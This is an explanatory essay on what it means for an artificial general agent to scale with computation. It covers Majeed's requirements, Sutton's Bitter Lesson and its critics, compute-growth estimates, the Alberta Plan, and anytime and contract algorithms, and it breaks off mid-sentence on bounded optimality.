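# Scalability with computation as a design requirement for artificial general agents

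## What does it mean for an agent to scale with computation?

An artificial agent scales with computation if it performs better with more computing time, memory or hardware, and only gradually worse with less. A chess program, for example, tends to play better the longer it can search before each move, and it still plays sensibly on an old laptop. This property matters to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims at systems that can handle almost any task a person can, because the general designs that theorists understand best would need more computation than any machine could supply. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021), a doctoral thesis, makes scalability with computation one of four design requirements that a general agent has to meet before anyone could build it.

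### The agent and its environment

Majeed works in general reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn to collect reward and assumes as little as possible about their environment. The agent and environment take turns. The environment sends a percept, which consists of what the agent's sensors pick up and a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, which may affect every later percept. The sequence of percepts and actions so far, e₁a₁e₂a₂…eₙ, is called the history.

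A policy is a function π: H → Δ(A) that maps each finite history to a probability distribution over the agent's next action. The environment is a function μ: H × A → Δ(E) that maps a history and an action to a probability distribution over the next percept. The agent's goal is a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

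Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to choose well. Majeed drops this assumption because the real world rarely satisfies it. The agent may then need its whole history, which never repeats because it grows with every step. With only two actions and two percepts, there are 2 × 4ⁿ⁻¹ possible histories at step n, or about 524,000 at the tenth step and 550 billion at the twentieth. An agent that stored a separate decision for each would fill any memory within a few dozen steps.

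These definitions do not include computation. A policy is a mathematical function, and its values are the same whether a machine takes a microsecond or a century to compute them. To define scaling, we have to add a computation budget. Let V(c) be the expected return that an agent earns with c units of computation. Scalability is then a claim about the shape of V(c), and people who disagree about the term mostly disagree about which shape it requires and what c measures.

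### The four requirements and their origin

Majeed calls an AGI agent realizable if it can run on a physical system, with limited processing power and storage. He finds the existing proposals for general agents too demanding (AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is not even computable), while specialized programs run well enough but fail outside their own domain. A realizable agent has to avoid both faults, and he lists four "milestones" toward building one. Scalability means that performance improves with resources and declines gracefully without them. Specification means that people can state what they want from the agent. Robustness means that the agent can cope with small disturbances and recover from them, and assurance means that people have some way to monitor and control it. He considers all four essential to a realizable, beneficial and safe AGI, though he grants that the list is incomplete.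 In the thesis he pursues only scalability and sets the other three aside by assumption.

Those other three come from AI safety research. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments, each with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaves as intended. It divides the problems into two groups, robustness and specification. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, one of the paper's co-authors, and Vishal Maini wrote the opening post of DeepMind's safety research blog. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced it as a post that "categorizes AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance". Majeed uses the same three names and cites the post for robustness.

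For the list as a whole, he cites a survey from a few months earlier, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018). It compares the research agendas of several institutes and identifies seven recurring clusters of problems: value specification, reliability, corrigibility (whether an agent cooperates when people try to fix it), security, safe learning, intelligibility and societal consequences. Most of these fit the later scheme fairly easily. Value specification becomes specification, security and safe learning go under robustness, and corrigibility and intelligibility go under assurance. Reliability, by which Everitt and colleagues mean that an agent keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it, could go in more than one category.

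None of the seven clusters covers whether the agent would run on a real machine. The idea of scalability comes instead from Hutter's theory of universal agents. Majeed also calls a scalable AGI a "(universal) anytime algorithm". A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment, and its answers improve the longer it runs.

Some requirements that share a name also differ in strength. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines robustness as a guarantee that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, whereas Majeed requires only that it tolerate slight perturbations. This much weaker requirement may be too weak for an agent that is supposed to move between a laptop and a supercomputer. On assurance, CSET stresses that human operators can analyse and understand the system, while Majeed stresses that they can monitor and control it.

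### A theorem prover with a budget

Majeed illustrates scalability with an agent that proves mathematical theorems by searching a space of possible proofs. He writes that the chance of a wrong or incomplete proof "should be a function of the resources". On a supercomputer, the same agent may produce correct and complete proofs with high probability.

He attaches no numbers to the example, but a toy version is easy to build. Suppose the prover generates candidate proofs one at a time, each candidate is correct with probability 0.001 independently of the rest, and a checking program accepts a correct proof and rejects everything else. After k tests the prover has failed only if all k candidates were wrong, which happens with probability 0.999ᵏ. Its chance of success is therefore

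P(k) = 1 − 0.999ᵏ.

For comparison, take a fixed table of answers that somebody prepared in advance. It solves 20% of the theorems and ignores any further budget.

| Candidates tested | Prover succeeds | Fixed table succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 20% |
| 223 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20% |

With a budget of 100 tests, the table is the better choice. The curves cross at about 223 tests, and the prover stays ahead from then on. Measuring at a single budget can't reveal this, so a claim about scalability has to cover the whole curve.

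The example is kinder than most real problems. Checking a formal proof is usually far cheaper than finding one, and the toy prover depends on that completely. Take the checker away and a thousand candidates are no better than one, since the prover has no way to tell which of them to hand over. (The toy version also never returns a *wrong* proof, only no proof, so it captures just half of what Majeed had in mind.)

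### Three claims that people run together

"Scales with computation" can mean at least three things. Monotonic improvement means that more computation never makes the agent worse, so V(c) never falls as c rises. Graceful decline means that a small cut in computation reduces performance only slightly, so V(c) has no sudden drops. Convergence, the strongest of the three, means that V(c) approaches the best value any policy could achieve as c grows without limit. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, listed these as separate properties they wanted in reasoning systems that work under deadlines, such as programs for urgent medical decisions. In the paragraph on scalability, Majeed clearly requires improvement and graceful decline but does not require convergence, although much of the theory behind the thesis is about optimality.

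The toy prover satisfies all three. An extra test never lowers the chance of success, losing one test never reduces it by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and it tends to 1 as the number of tests grows. But "graceful" only applies to small cuts. Halving the number of tests from 5,000 to 2,500 lowers the chance of success from 99.3% to 91.8%, which most users would accept, while halving it from 1,000 to 500 lowers the chance from 63.2% to 39.4%.

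Other systems satisfy only some of the claims. Monotonic improvement fails more often than one might expect. A speech parser, for instance, keeps many scored guesses about what the speaker said, and its top-scoring guess after two seconds may be worse than its top-scoring guess after one. *Anytime Algorithms for Speech Parsing?* (1994) concludes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to get answers from such systems that improve steadily with computing time.

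An agent can improve with more computation without declining gracefully when it has less. Some algorithms must be given their running time in advance. They return better answers when that time is longer, but *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) points out that their output may be meaningless if they are interrupted before it is up. Performance can also drop abruptly in a program that converges to the optimal answer. For example, a program that compares every possible route before it names the shortest one has no answer to give until it finishes.

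Convergence fails if the agent's method cannot solve some problems at any budget. Suppose that for 30% of theorems, the prover can never generate a proof. Its success rate is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.999ᵏ), which still rises smoothly with the budget but levels off at 70%.

A fixed table's performance never falls when the budget grows or shrinks, so it meets the first two conditions, but nobody would call it scalable. The definition must also require that performance rise with the budget over some range that matters. In what follows, scalability means that performance rises in this way as the budget grows and declines gracefully as it shrinks, while convergence is a separate and stronger property.

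Extra computation never makes a well-behaved algorithm's answer worse, but it can make the outcome worse by delaying the answer. Horvitz and Breese modelled the value of an answer after t seconds as 1 − e^(−rt), where r sets how fast the answer improves. (The prover's curve has the same shape, since 0.999ᵏ is about e^(−0.001k).) They then subtracted a penalty for every second of delay. With r = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.04 per second, it is best to stop after 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the penalty doubles, it is best to stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value is only 0.02. Past that point the answer keeps improving, but the added harm from delay, such as a patient getting sicker, outweighs the improvement. Extra computation can therefore hurt an agent that always uses its whole budget, but not one that can decline to use it.

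### Which resource?

Majeed refers to "resources" in general and mentions processing power and storage. The term covers at least five different quantities, and an agent may scale with one but not another.

Training computation goes into learning before anyone uses the system, while test-time computation goes into search or reasoning during use. The k in the prover's formula is test-time computation. The two can substitute for each other. If a round of training raised the prover's chance per candidate from 0.001 to 0.01, then 100 tests would achieve what used to take 1,000. Whether this saves computation overall depends on how much the training uses and how many theorems there are to prove.

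Whether an agent scales depends on which resource is increased. More test-time computation doesn't help the fixed table prove more theorems, but more storage filled with more prepared answers does.

Running more copies of an agent does not make the agent itself better, though people easily confuse the two. Ten provers that each test 100 different candidates do the work of one prover that tests 1,000, in a tenth of the time, but if ten identical provers all test the same 100 candidates, they achieve no more than one would. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) notes that running more instances of a system does not raise the intelligence of the individual model, although a large organization of instances might be far more capable collectively. The paper also distinguishes faster sequential processing from wider parallel processing. A problem whose steps depend on one another gains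 a lot from faster processing and little from more parallelism.

Experience, the number of interactions an agent has had with its environment, is distinct from computation, but the two are easy to confuse because learning usually uses both. In Majeed's definition of an asymptotically optimal policy, n, the number of time steps, goes to infinity. A theorem of that form shows that the agent does nearly as well as possible once it has seen enough of the world, but not how a faster processor would affect it on day one. Unlimited computation can't make up for missing experience either, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment may have to take some poor actions to learn about it, however long it thinks first. The distinction is somewhat less sharp for agents that can be copied, since, as Genewein and colleagues note, digital agents can store their experiences and share them with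 one another. Many copies can then gather in a day what one would need months to gather.

### Slope and level

Scalability is how much an agent's performance changes when its computation budget changes, while efficiency is how much performance it gets from a given budget. Genewein and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency by the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Their example is AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The computation needed to train a model that matches it has since fallen by a factor of about three per year. This progress comes from people finding better algorithms, which improve performance at every budget. It is not evidence that any one of those algorithms improves when it gets more hardware.

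In the toy example, the prover whose candidates succeed with probability 0.01 is about ten times as efficient as the original. It reaches a 63% chance of success after 100 tests instead of 1,000, and 99.3% after 500 instead of 5,000. Both provers scale and approach certainty. But between 1,000 and 5,000 tests, the original gains 36 percentage points while the more efficient prover gains almost nothing, because it is already above 99.99% at 1,000 tests. Someone who looked only at the slope in that range would conclude that the original scales better.

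## Why ask this of a general agent?

A thermostat does not need to scale with computation, because its designer knew the whole task in advance and a faster processor would not help it. People who want a general agent to scale usually give four reasons: its designer cannot know its tasks in advance, methods that scale have a good historical record, computing power keeps growing, and the world is too large for any agent to model exactly. These reasons mostly support wanting an agent that improves with more computation, and give less support for wanting one that degrades gracefully with less.

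### When the designer does not know the task

Suppose a designer wants a program that finds its way through mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square is either open or blocked. The designer could solve a single maze on paper and store the route. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible grids, or about 10³⁰, and no memory could hold a route for each, so the designer has to supply a method for finding routes. Breadth-first search, which spreads out from the entrance one step at a time, takes a few lines of code and solves every maze that has a solution.

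The designer of a general agent faces the same problem as the designer of a maze-solving program, but with far more at stake. Because the designer cannot assume a particular domain, they cannot build in its solution, so the agent has to compute one after it starts running. This reasoning seems sound.

It only shows that the agent must compute *something*. The maze program visits each square at most once, so it finishes within 100 visits, and a computer a thousand times faster finds the same route slightly sooner. To show that the agent should keep improving with more computation, the argument must also assume that some tasks are too hard to solve completely with any feasible amount of computation. In chess, for example, if every position offers 35 legal moves, a game in which each player moves 40 times can unfold in more than 10¹²³ ways. A general agent has to expect tasks like this, and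 its designer does not know which ones or how long the agent will have for each. The uncertainty about time is also the best reason to want graceful decline, because an agent that gets an hour for one task and a second for the next must act sensibly in both cases.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scalability is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He gives four cases.

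The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible continuations, sped up by special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and the result dismayed them. They said that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way.

The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge, and Sutton judges that all of it proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search effectively at scale. The Go programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

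His example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from a noisy signal. The statistical entrants did much more computation, and they won. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation.

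Early computer vision programs searched for edges, for simple solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or for hand-designed image features known as SIFT. Modern neural networks use none of these and perform much better.

Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build their knowledge into the system, which helps at first and is personally satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He thinks these two methods can use almost any amount of computation. Search uses it mostly at test time, and learning uses it mostly during training.

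Sutton uses only four cases, which he picked because they illustrate his point, and he does not count the projects that relied on search or learning and failed. All four cases also concern narrow systems. The 1997 chess program could only play chess, so its victory shows that a general *method* can beat a specialized one within a single domain. Concluding that a general *agent* built from such methods would improve across many domains at once requires an extrapolation, although a reasonable one.

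Sutton wrote that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", though readers often take the essay to mean that human knowledge is worthless. He complained that the two conflict in practice because researchers who spend their time on one do not spend it on the other. He repeated this in 2026 on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In the transcript, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and that he wants "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation".

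### How general are the general methods?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in a blog post, *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the supposedly general methods contain a great deal of human design. His main example was convolution, which Sutton lists among the few things still built into modern vision networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image because its designers know that a cat's position doesn't change what it is.

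Convolution greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. A layer that turns a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels into another of the same size needs about 2.5 billion weights if every output pixel has its own connection to every input pixel, whereas a single three-by-three convolutional filter needs nine. A network without convolution would have to learn from examples what the designers already knew, and Brooks expected this to increase the computation needed for learning by orders of magnitude. He added that people still had to design each network's architecture and collect its training data, and that a fair comparison should count this work too.

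Sutton's defenders can reply that convolution is a different kind of knowledge from a chess opening or a list of phonemes. It encodes nothing specific to cats, and it remains useful however large the network gets. On this view, the lesson applies only to built-in knowledge that stops helping as computation grows. I think this reading is right, but it makes the lesson less useful as advice. Researchers in the 1970s had no obvious way to know that phonemes would turn out to be the wrong kind of knowledge, and the essay gives no test they could have used.

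Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019) that data is often scarcer than computation. A system with plenty of data can learn the structure of a problem for itself, but one with little data has to rely on human assumptions. Chess and Go are unusual because their rules provide a perfect simulator, so a program can use computation to generate as many practice games as needed. Self-driving cars have no perfect simulator to generate examples of rare accidents.

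An agent that acts in the world collects its own data, which answers part of this objection. But the physical world runs in real time, so a faster processor does not make a crop grow or a patient recover sooner. In such slow domains, Welling's point still holds, and an agent with good built-in assumptions may stay ahead for a long time.

### What ten times more computation buys in chess

Genewein and colleagues accept that more search can mean more intelligence, but they point out that giving brute-force search more computation fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, because the number of positions grows exponentially with depth.

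Suppose again that every position has 35 legal moves, and count each player's turn as one move. To look d moves ahead, a brute-force program has to examine about 35ᵈ positions, so a program that can examine N positions reaches a depth of

d = log N / log 35.

Ten times more computation therefore adds log 10 / log 35, or about 0.65 of a move, whatever the starting budget.

Alpha-beta pruning does better by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the final choice, for instance because the opponent already has a better reply. If the program always examines the best move first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the number of positions in a full search, which doubles the depth it can reach with the same computation. Ten times more computation then adds about 1.3 moves.

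| Positions examined | Depth by brute force | Depth with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.8 moves | 11.7 moves |
| 10 billion | 6.5 moves | 13.0 moves |
| 1 billion billion | 11.7 moves | 23.3 moves |

A brute-force program would need a billion times more computation to search as deep as the pruning program does with a billion positions. The better algorithm improves both performance at a given amount of computation and the gain from adding more, since each further tenfold increase adds twice as much depth as it would with brute force.

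This counts against brute force, but less clearly against Sutton, who asks for clever algorithms as long as they scale. Pruning is a good example, because it contains no knowledge of chess and works in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. But real programs can't achieve its ideal case, because a program that could always pick the best move to examine first would not need to search. They have to estimate which move is best, so they gain between 0.65 and 1.3 moves, and better estimates require knowledge of chess that either a person wrote in or the program learned. Genewein and colleagues credit most breakthroughs to improvements of this kind, such as better heuristics and learned estimates of how good a position is.

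### Computing power keeps growing

Sutton attributes the historical pattern to the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if the computation available to their agents were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve the agents. But much more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and a design that cannot use it falls behind.

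Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, estimate that "effective compute", which combines gains from hardware, spending and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware has multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and better algorithms add a threefold yearly gain. The product of these factors is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

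However, a design doesn't always benefit from all three factors. An unchanged program gains nothing from better algorithms, and one whose owner has a fixed budget gains nothing from the growth in spending. Compounding the estimates over ten years shows how large the difference is.

| What grows | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75 times | 550,000 times |
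| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10 times (rounded) | 10 billion times |

Even the slowest of these rates can change which design performs better. With a budget of 100 tests, the toy theorem prover did worse than the fixed table of answers, and it needed 2.23 times that budget to match it. If the budget grew 1.5 times a year, the prover would catch up in about two years. At 3.75 times a year, it would take about seven months.

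Genewein and colleagues caution that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties multiply along with the factors, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than tenfold. They call their figure conservative because most published estimates are higher. Growth in spending looks hardest to sustain, since ten more years at 2.5 times a year would multiply spending by more than 9,500. Even without that growth, they expect better hardware and algorithms to cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. Brooks was more doubtful about hardware, and argued in 2019 that Moore's law was already slowing.

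Ability also need not grow in proportion to computation. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which each equal step in capability requires multiplying computation by the same factor, so exponential growth in computation produces only linear progress. In brute-force chess, for example, a tenfold increase in computation every year would let the program search about two moves further ahead every three years.

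Even if computing power keeps growing, this argument is only about how designs compete, and a design that loses to another can still do its job. An agent that did everything its users needed on today's hardware would not be defective just for failing to benefit from tomorrow's. Growth in computing power therefore gives researchers a better reason to work on scalable methods than to call scalability a condition of general intelligence.

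### A world bigger than any agent

The fourth argument, which does not depend on the price of computers, rests on the "big world hypothesis". Khurram Javed, then Sutton's doctoral student, and Sutton proposed in 2024 that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems in the world could not fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. Every agent therefore has to approximate the world, and one with more capacity should be able to do so better. If this is right, no agent will ever have so much computation that more would be useless.

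Sutton and Javed also conclude that an agent has to keep learning. A delivery robot might work in a city of 10,000 streets but have enough memory for only 100. If it memorizes 100 streets and stops learning, and its deliveries take it everywhere equally often, it knows its current street 1% of the time. If it keeps replacing old streets with nearby ones, it knows its surroundings most of the time, but has to relearn whenever it changes district. A larger memory lets it relearn less often.

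Two papers from 2025 study this situation formally. Earlier researchers had usually imposed the limit by hand, for example by capping the agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and can reduce the benefit of scaling up, so they place the agent inside its environment instead.

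Lewandowski and colleagues model the environment as a computation that can run any program and follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its immediate neighbourhood. An agent is a finite patch of such a world. Some of its cells take input, some produce output, and the rest hold its internal state. The world is always larger than the patch, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a sufficiently large agent could outgrow its environment. They prove that, under a condition on where the patch's inputs lie, this setup is equivalent to an agent acting in an infinite-state version of a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its world.

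They then give the agent a goal called interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. They prove that capacity limits interactivity, since the agent has to divide its capacity between making its behaviour more complex and predicting it better. In their experiments, they measured how much lower an agent's prediction error was when it kept learning than when it stopped. Deep linear networks, which have many layers but can only compute linear functions, sustained more interactivity as their capacity grew. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind used in most modern AI, struggled to sustain it.

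An agent in a big world therefore has a use for extra capacity, but may not be able to use it. The result also does not establish that more capacity leads to more reward, because interactivity is different from reward and the experiments used a synthetic problem.

How much an agent gains also depends on how it allocates its capacity. In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) study an agent with limited capacity that must predict a sequence from a simple linear system with random noise. When the problem splits into separate parts, they show how to divide capacity among the parts optimally in the long run. They describe this as a first step, and a linear system is a very simple environment.

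### From the lesson to design rules

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) turns these ideas into twelve steps for building an agent. It calls for an initial design that is as simple, general and scalable as possible, with any complexity coming from the agent's long interaction with a complex world.

One rule is that the agent should learn from ordinary experience, meaning its observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets or human help. Sutton and colleagues agree that human input can improve performance, but they give it low priority because it typically does not scale with computation. Another rule, which they call temporal uniformity, is that the agent should treat every moment alike. It has no separate training phase, and if it learns or plans at all, it does so at every time step.

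They also want algorithms to take over choices that experts now make. Consider a simple learner that predicts a number y from a set of input features xᵢ. When it finds out the correct value y*, it adjusts the weight wᵢ on each feature:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ.

The step size αᵢ determines how far the weight moves. Usually an expert uses knowledge of the problem to choose one step size for all the weights. Sutton and colleagues want a second learning algorithm to set a separate step size for each weight. This partly answers Brooks because it removes some of the hidden human effort, although a person still has to design the second algorithm.

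The rule about planning comes closest to graceful decline. At every time step, the agent has to interpret its latest observation, choose an action and update its estimates of future reward. When there is time, it also plans in the background, using a learned model of the world to predict what different actions would lead to. An agent with less computation plans less but still acts, though it can't keep up with its environment if it has too little to finish the compulsory work at each step.

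The eleventh step is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until reaching it. In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Sutton lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in five stages.

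A household robot could construct a feature, such as whether a door is open, and set itself the subtask of opening the door. It would then learn an option that does this, and a model of what happens when it uses the option, including how much reward it collects on the way. Finally, it would plan with that model, so it could think about opening the door without working through every arm movement. The Alberta Plan adds a process that keeps checking which features, subtasks, options and models are useful and replaces the others. The agent chooses the abstractions instead of the designer, and with more computation it can build and test more of them.

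Nobody has yet shown that a complete agent of this kind works. In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company, to found Oak Lab. The lab will focus on learning from experience rather than from large datasets, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, they describe continual learning in deep networks as an unsolved algorithmic problem. Updating all of a network's weights on one new example can destroy much of what it learned before. They hope to prevent this with separate step sizes and with an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. Sutton says they have "a vision and inklings" of how to complete all the steps.

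Oak Lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many parameters would probably take more power. Sutton answered that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so running the agent on 2,000 watts today would be enough. The Alberta Plan had already argued that efficiency matters more as computing power grows, because computing power then determines more of how well an agent performs. The efficiency goal is therefore less at odds with Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* than it may seem.

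## How can an agent make good use of whatever computation it gets?

An agent that does not know how long it has to think needs a method that gives a usable answer early and a better one later. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) gives the example of a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. A classifier that always takes five seconds would give no answer in time if the robot had only three seconds, and would leave fifteen seconds unused if it had twenty.

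### Anytime algorithms and their profiles

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for methods that suit this robot. A user can stop such an algorithm at any moment, or pause and resume it with almost no overhead. Game-playing programs that search one move deeper on each pass are anytime algorithms, as are many numerical methods that refine an estimate step by step.

An algorithm's performance profile is the curve of expected answer quality against running time. It is the curve V(c) from the first section, applied to one algorithm and one decision. Some profiles are a single step, because the algorithm produces no useful answer until it finishes and doesn't improve that answer afterwards. Others rise gradually, with each extra second helping less than the one before. Dean and Boddy expect a single-step algorithm to do well when the time available hardly varies, and to do worse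 than a gradual one when the time varies a lot.

An agent can also use profiles to divide its time. Suppose two objects will both reach the end of the belt in four seconds. After t seconds of analysis, the robot classifies the first correctly with probability 1 − 0.5ᵗ and the second with probability 1 − 0.7ᵗ. Dean and Boddy's method for profiles with diminishing returns gives each slice of time to the object whose probability of correct classification would rise most. The first second goes to the first object (a gain of 0.5), the next to the second object (0.3), the third to the first object (0.25) and the fourth to the second (0.21). The robot then expects to classify 1.26 objects correctly, compared with 0.94 if it spends all four seconds on the first. When the deadlines differ, the method works backwards from the latest one.

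This assumes that the robot knows the profiles and that its decisions don't affect one another. Many systems violate the second assumption, because one component works on the output of another. If the robot misidentifies an object, even an excellent plan for grasping it may fail. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when a system combines several anytime algorithms.

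### Doubling the budget

Many useful algorithms may not have a usable answer if they are stopped early. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, distinguish interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance. For example, a contract algorithm might divide a robot's possible positions into a grid and compute the best movement from every square. A larger budget allows a finer grid, but if the computation is stopped halfway, the robot may have no plan. A language model with a fixed allowance of tokens for reasoning has a similar limit. Contract algorithms remain popular because they are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones.

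In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed a simple way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The agent runs it with a budget of 1, then starts again with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If someone interrupts, it returns the result of the longest run it has finished. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, when the agent has spent the time but does not yet have the result.

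| Current run's budget | Run ends at time | Longest run finished just before then | Loss factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

An interruption just before time 15 therefore leaves the agent with the result of the budget-4 run. Had it known the deadline, it could have spent nearly all 15 units on one run, so it has lost a factor of 15/4, or 3.75. In general, the run with budget 2ⁿ ends at time 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and the longest run before it had budget 2ⁿ⁻¹. The loss factor is

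(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹,

which approaches 4 but never reaches it. An interruption just after time 15 is much less costly, because the budget-8 run has finished and the factor is only about 1.9.

Doubling is also the best growth rate. If each run is g times as long as the last, the worst-case factor approaches g²/(g − 1), which has its minimum of 4 at g = 2 and rises to 4.5 at g = 1.5 and g = 3. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) showed how to sequence the runs optimally, and Bernstein and colleagues credit it with the proof that no schedule on a single processor, even an irregular one, has a factor below 4. With m processors that take turns starting longer runs, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible factor is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m. This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten, and it tends to 1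 as the number of processors grows.

An agent that doesn't know its deadline can match one that knew it all along if its processor is four times as fast. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* notes that this factor describes a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruption.

How much quality it loses on the same processor depends on the profile. Suppose the toy theorem prover from the first section were a contract algorithm that started over on every run. It would succeed 63% of the time with 1,000 tests in one run, but only 22% of the time with a quarter as many. Cutting 20,000 tests to 5,000 would lower its success rate by less than one percentage point. Real algorithms may lose less than the formula implies, because some can reuse work from one run to speed up the next.

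If the agent has an accurate forecast of the interruption time, it can stretch its budgets so that a run ends just before then, which reduces the loss factor to about 2. But if the interruption comes slightly earlier than predicted, the factor is close to 4 again. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) call such schedules brittle. Among the schedules that keep the worst-case factor at 4, they look for the one that performs best over a range of forecasting errors.

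### When is another computation worth its cost?

When an agent has no deadline but delay is harmful, it has to decide what to compute and when to stop. The standard answer comes from Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 definition of the value of a computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. That value is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for the computing. The agent should pick the computation with the highest value, and act as soon as none has a positive value.

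A computation is useful to an agent only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose an agent has to choose between action A, which is worth 10, and action B, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. B is worth 8 on average, so without further computation the agent picks A. A computation that reveals B's true value would lead the agent to switch half the time, raising the expected value of its choice from 10 to 11. The computation is therefore worthwhile if the delay loses less than 1 in value. If B were worth either 7 or 9, the same computation would not justify any loss from delay, because the agent would choose A whatever it found.

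Because the agent is assumed to "continue optimally", valuing one computation exactly means considering every sequence of computations that might follow it, which is usually harder than the original decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the resulting regress, in which choosing computations well itself takes a lot of computation, which another reasoner would have to manage, and so on.

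Practical systems therefore use approximations. One common shortcut is to value each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) attributes this shortcut to Lin and colleagues. Hay and colleagues used short-sighted rules of this kind to outperform planners that did not reason about their own computations.

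But the shortcut can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose A is still worth 10, and B's worth is the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 6. Learning one part can't change the decision, since even a 6 only raises B's expected worth to 9, so the short-sighted agent stops immediately. An agent that looked further ahead would examine the first part, and then the second if the first turned out to be 6. A quarter of the time it would find that B is worth 12, for an average gain of 0.5. If each computation reduces the gain by 0.1, the average reduction is 0.15, which leaves a net gain of 0.35.

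### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a way out of the regress. Instead of asking for the best action, or the best computation before each action, they ask for the best program. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is

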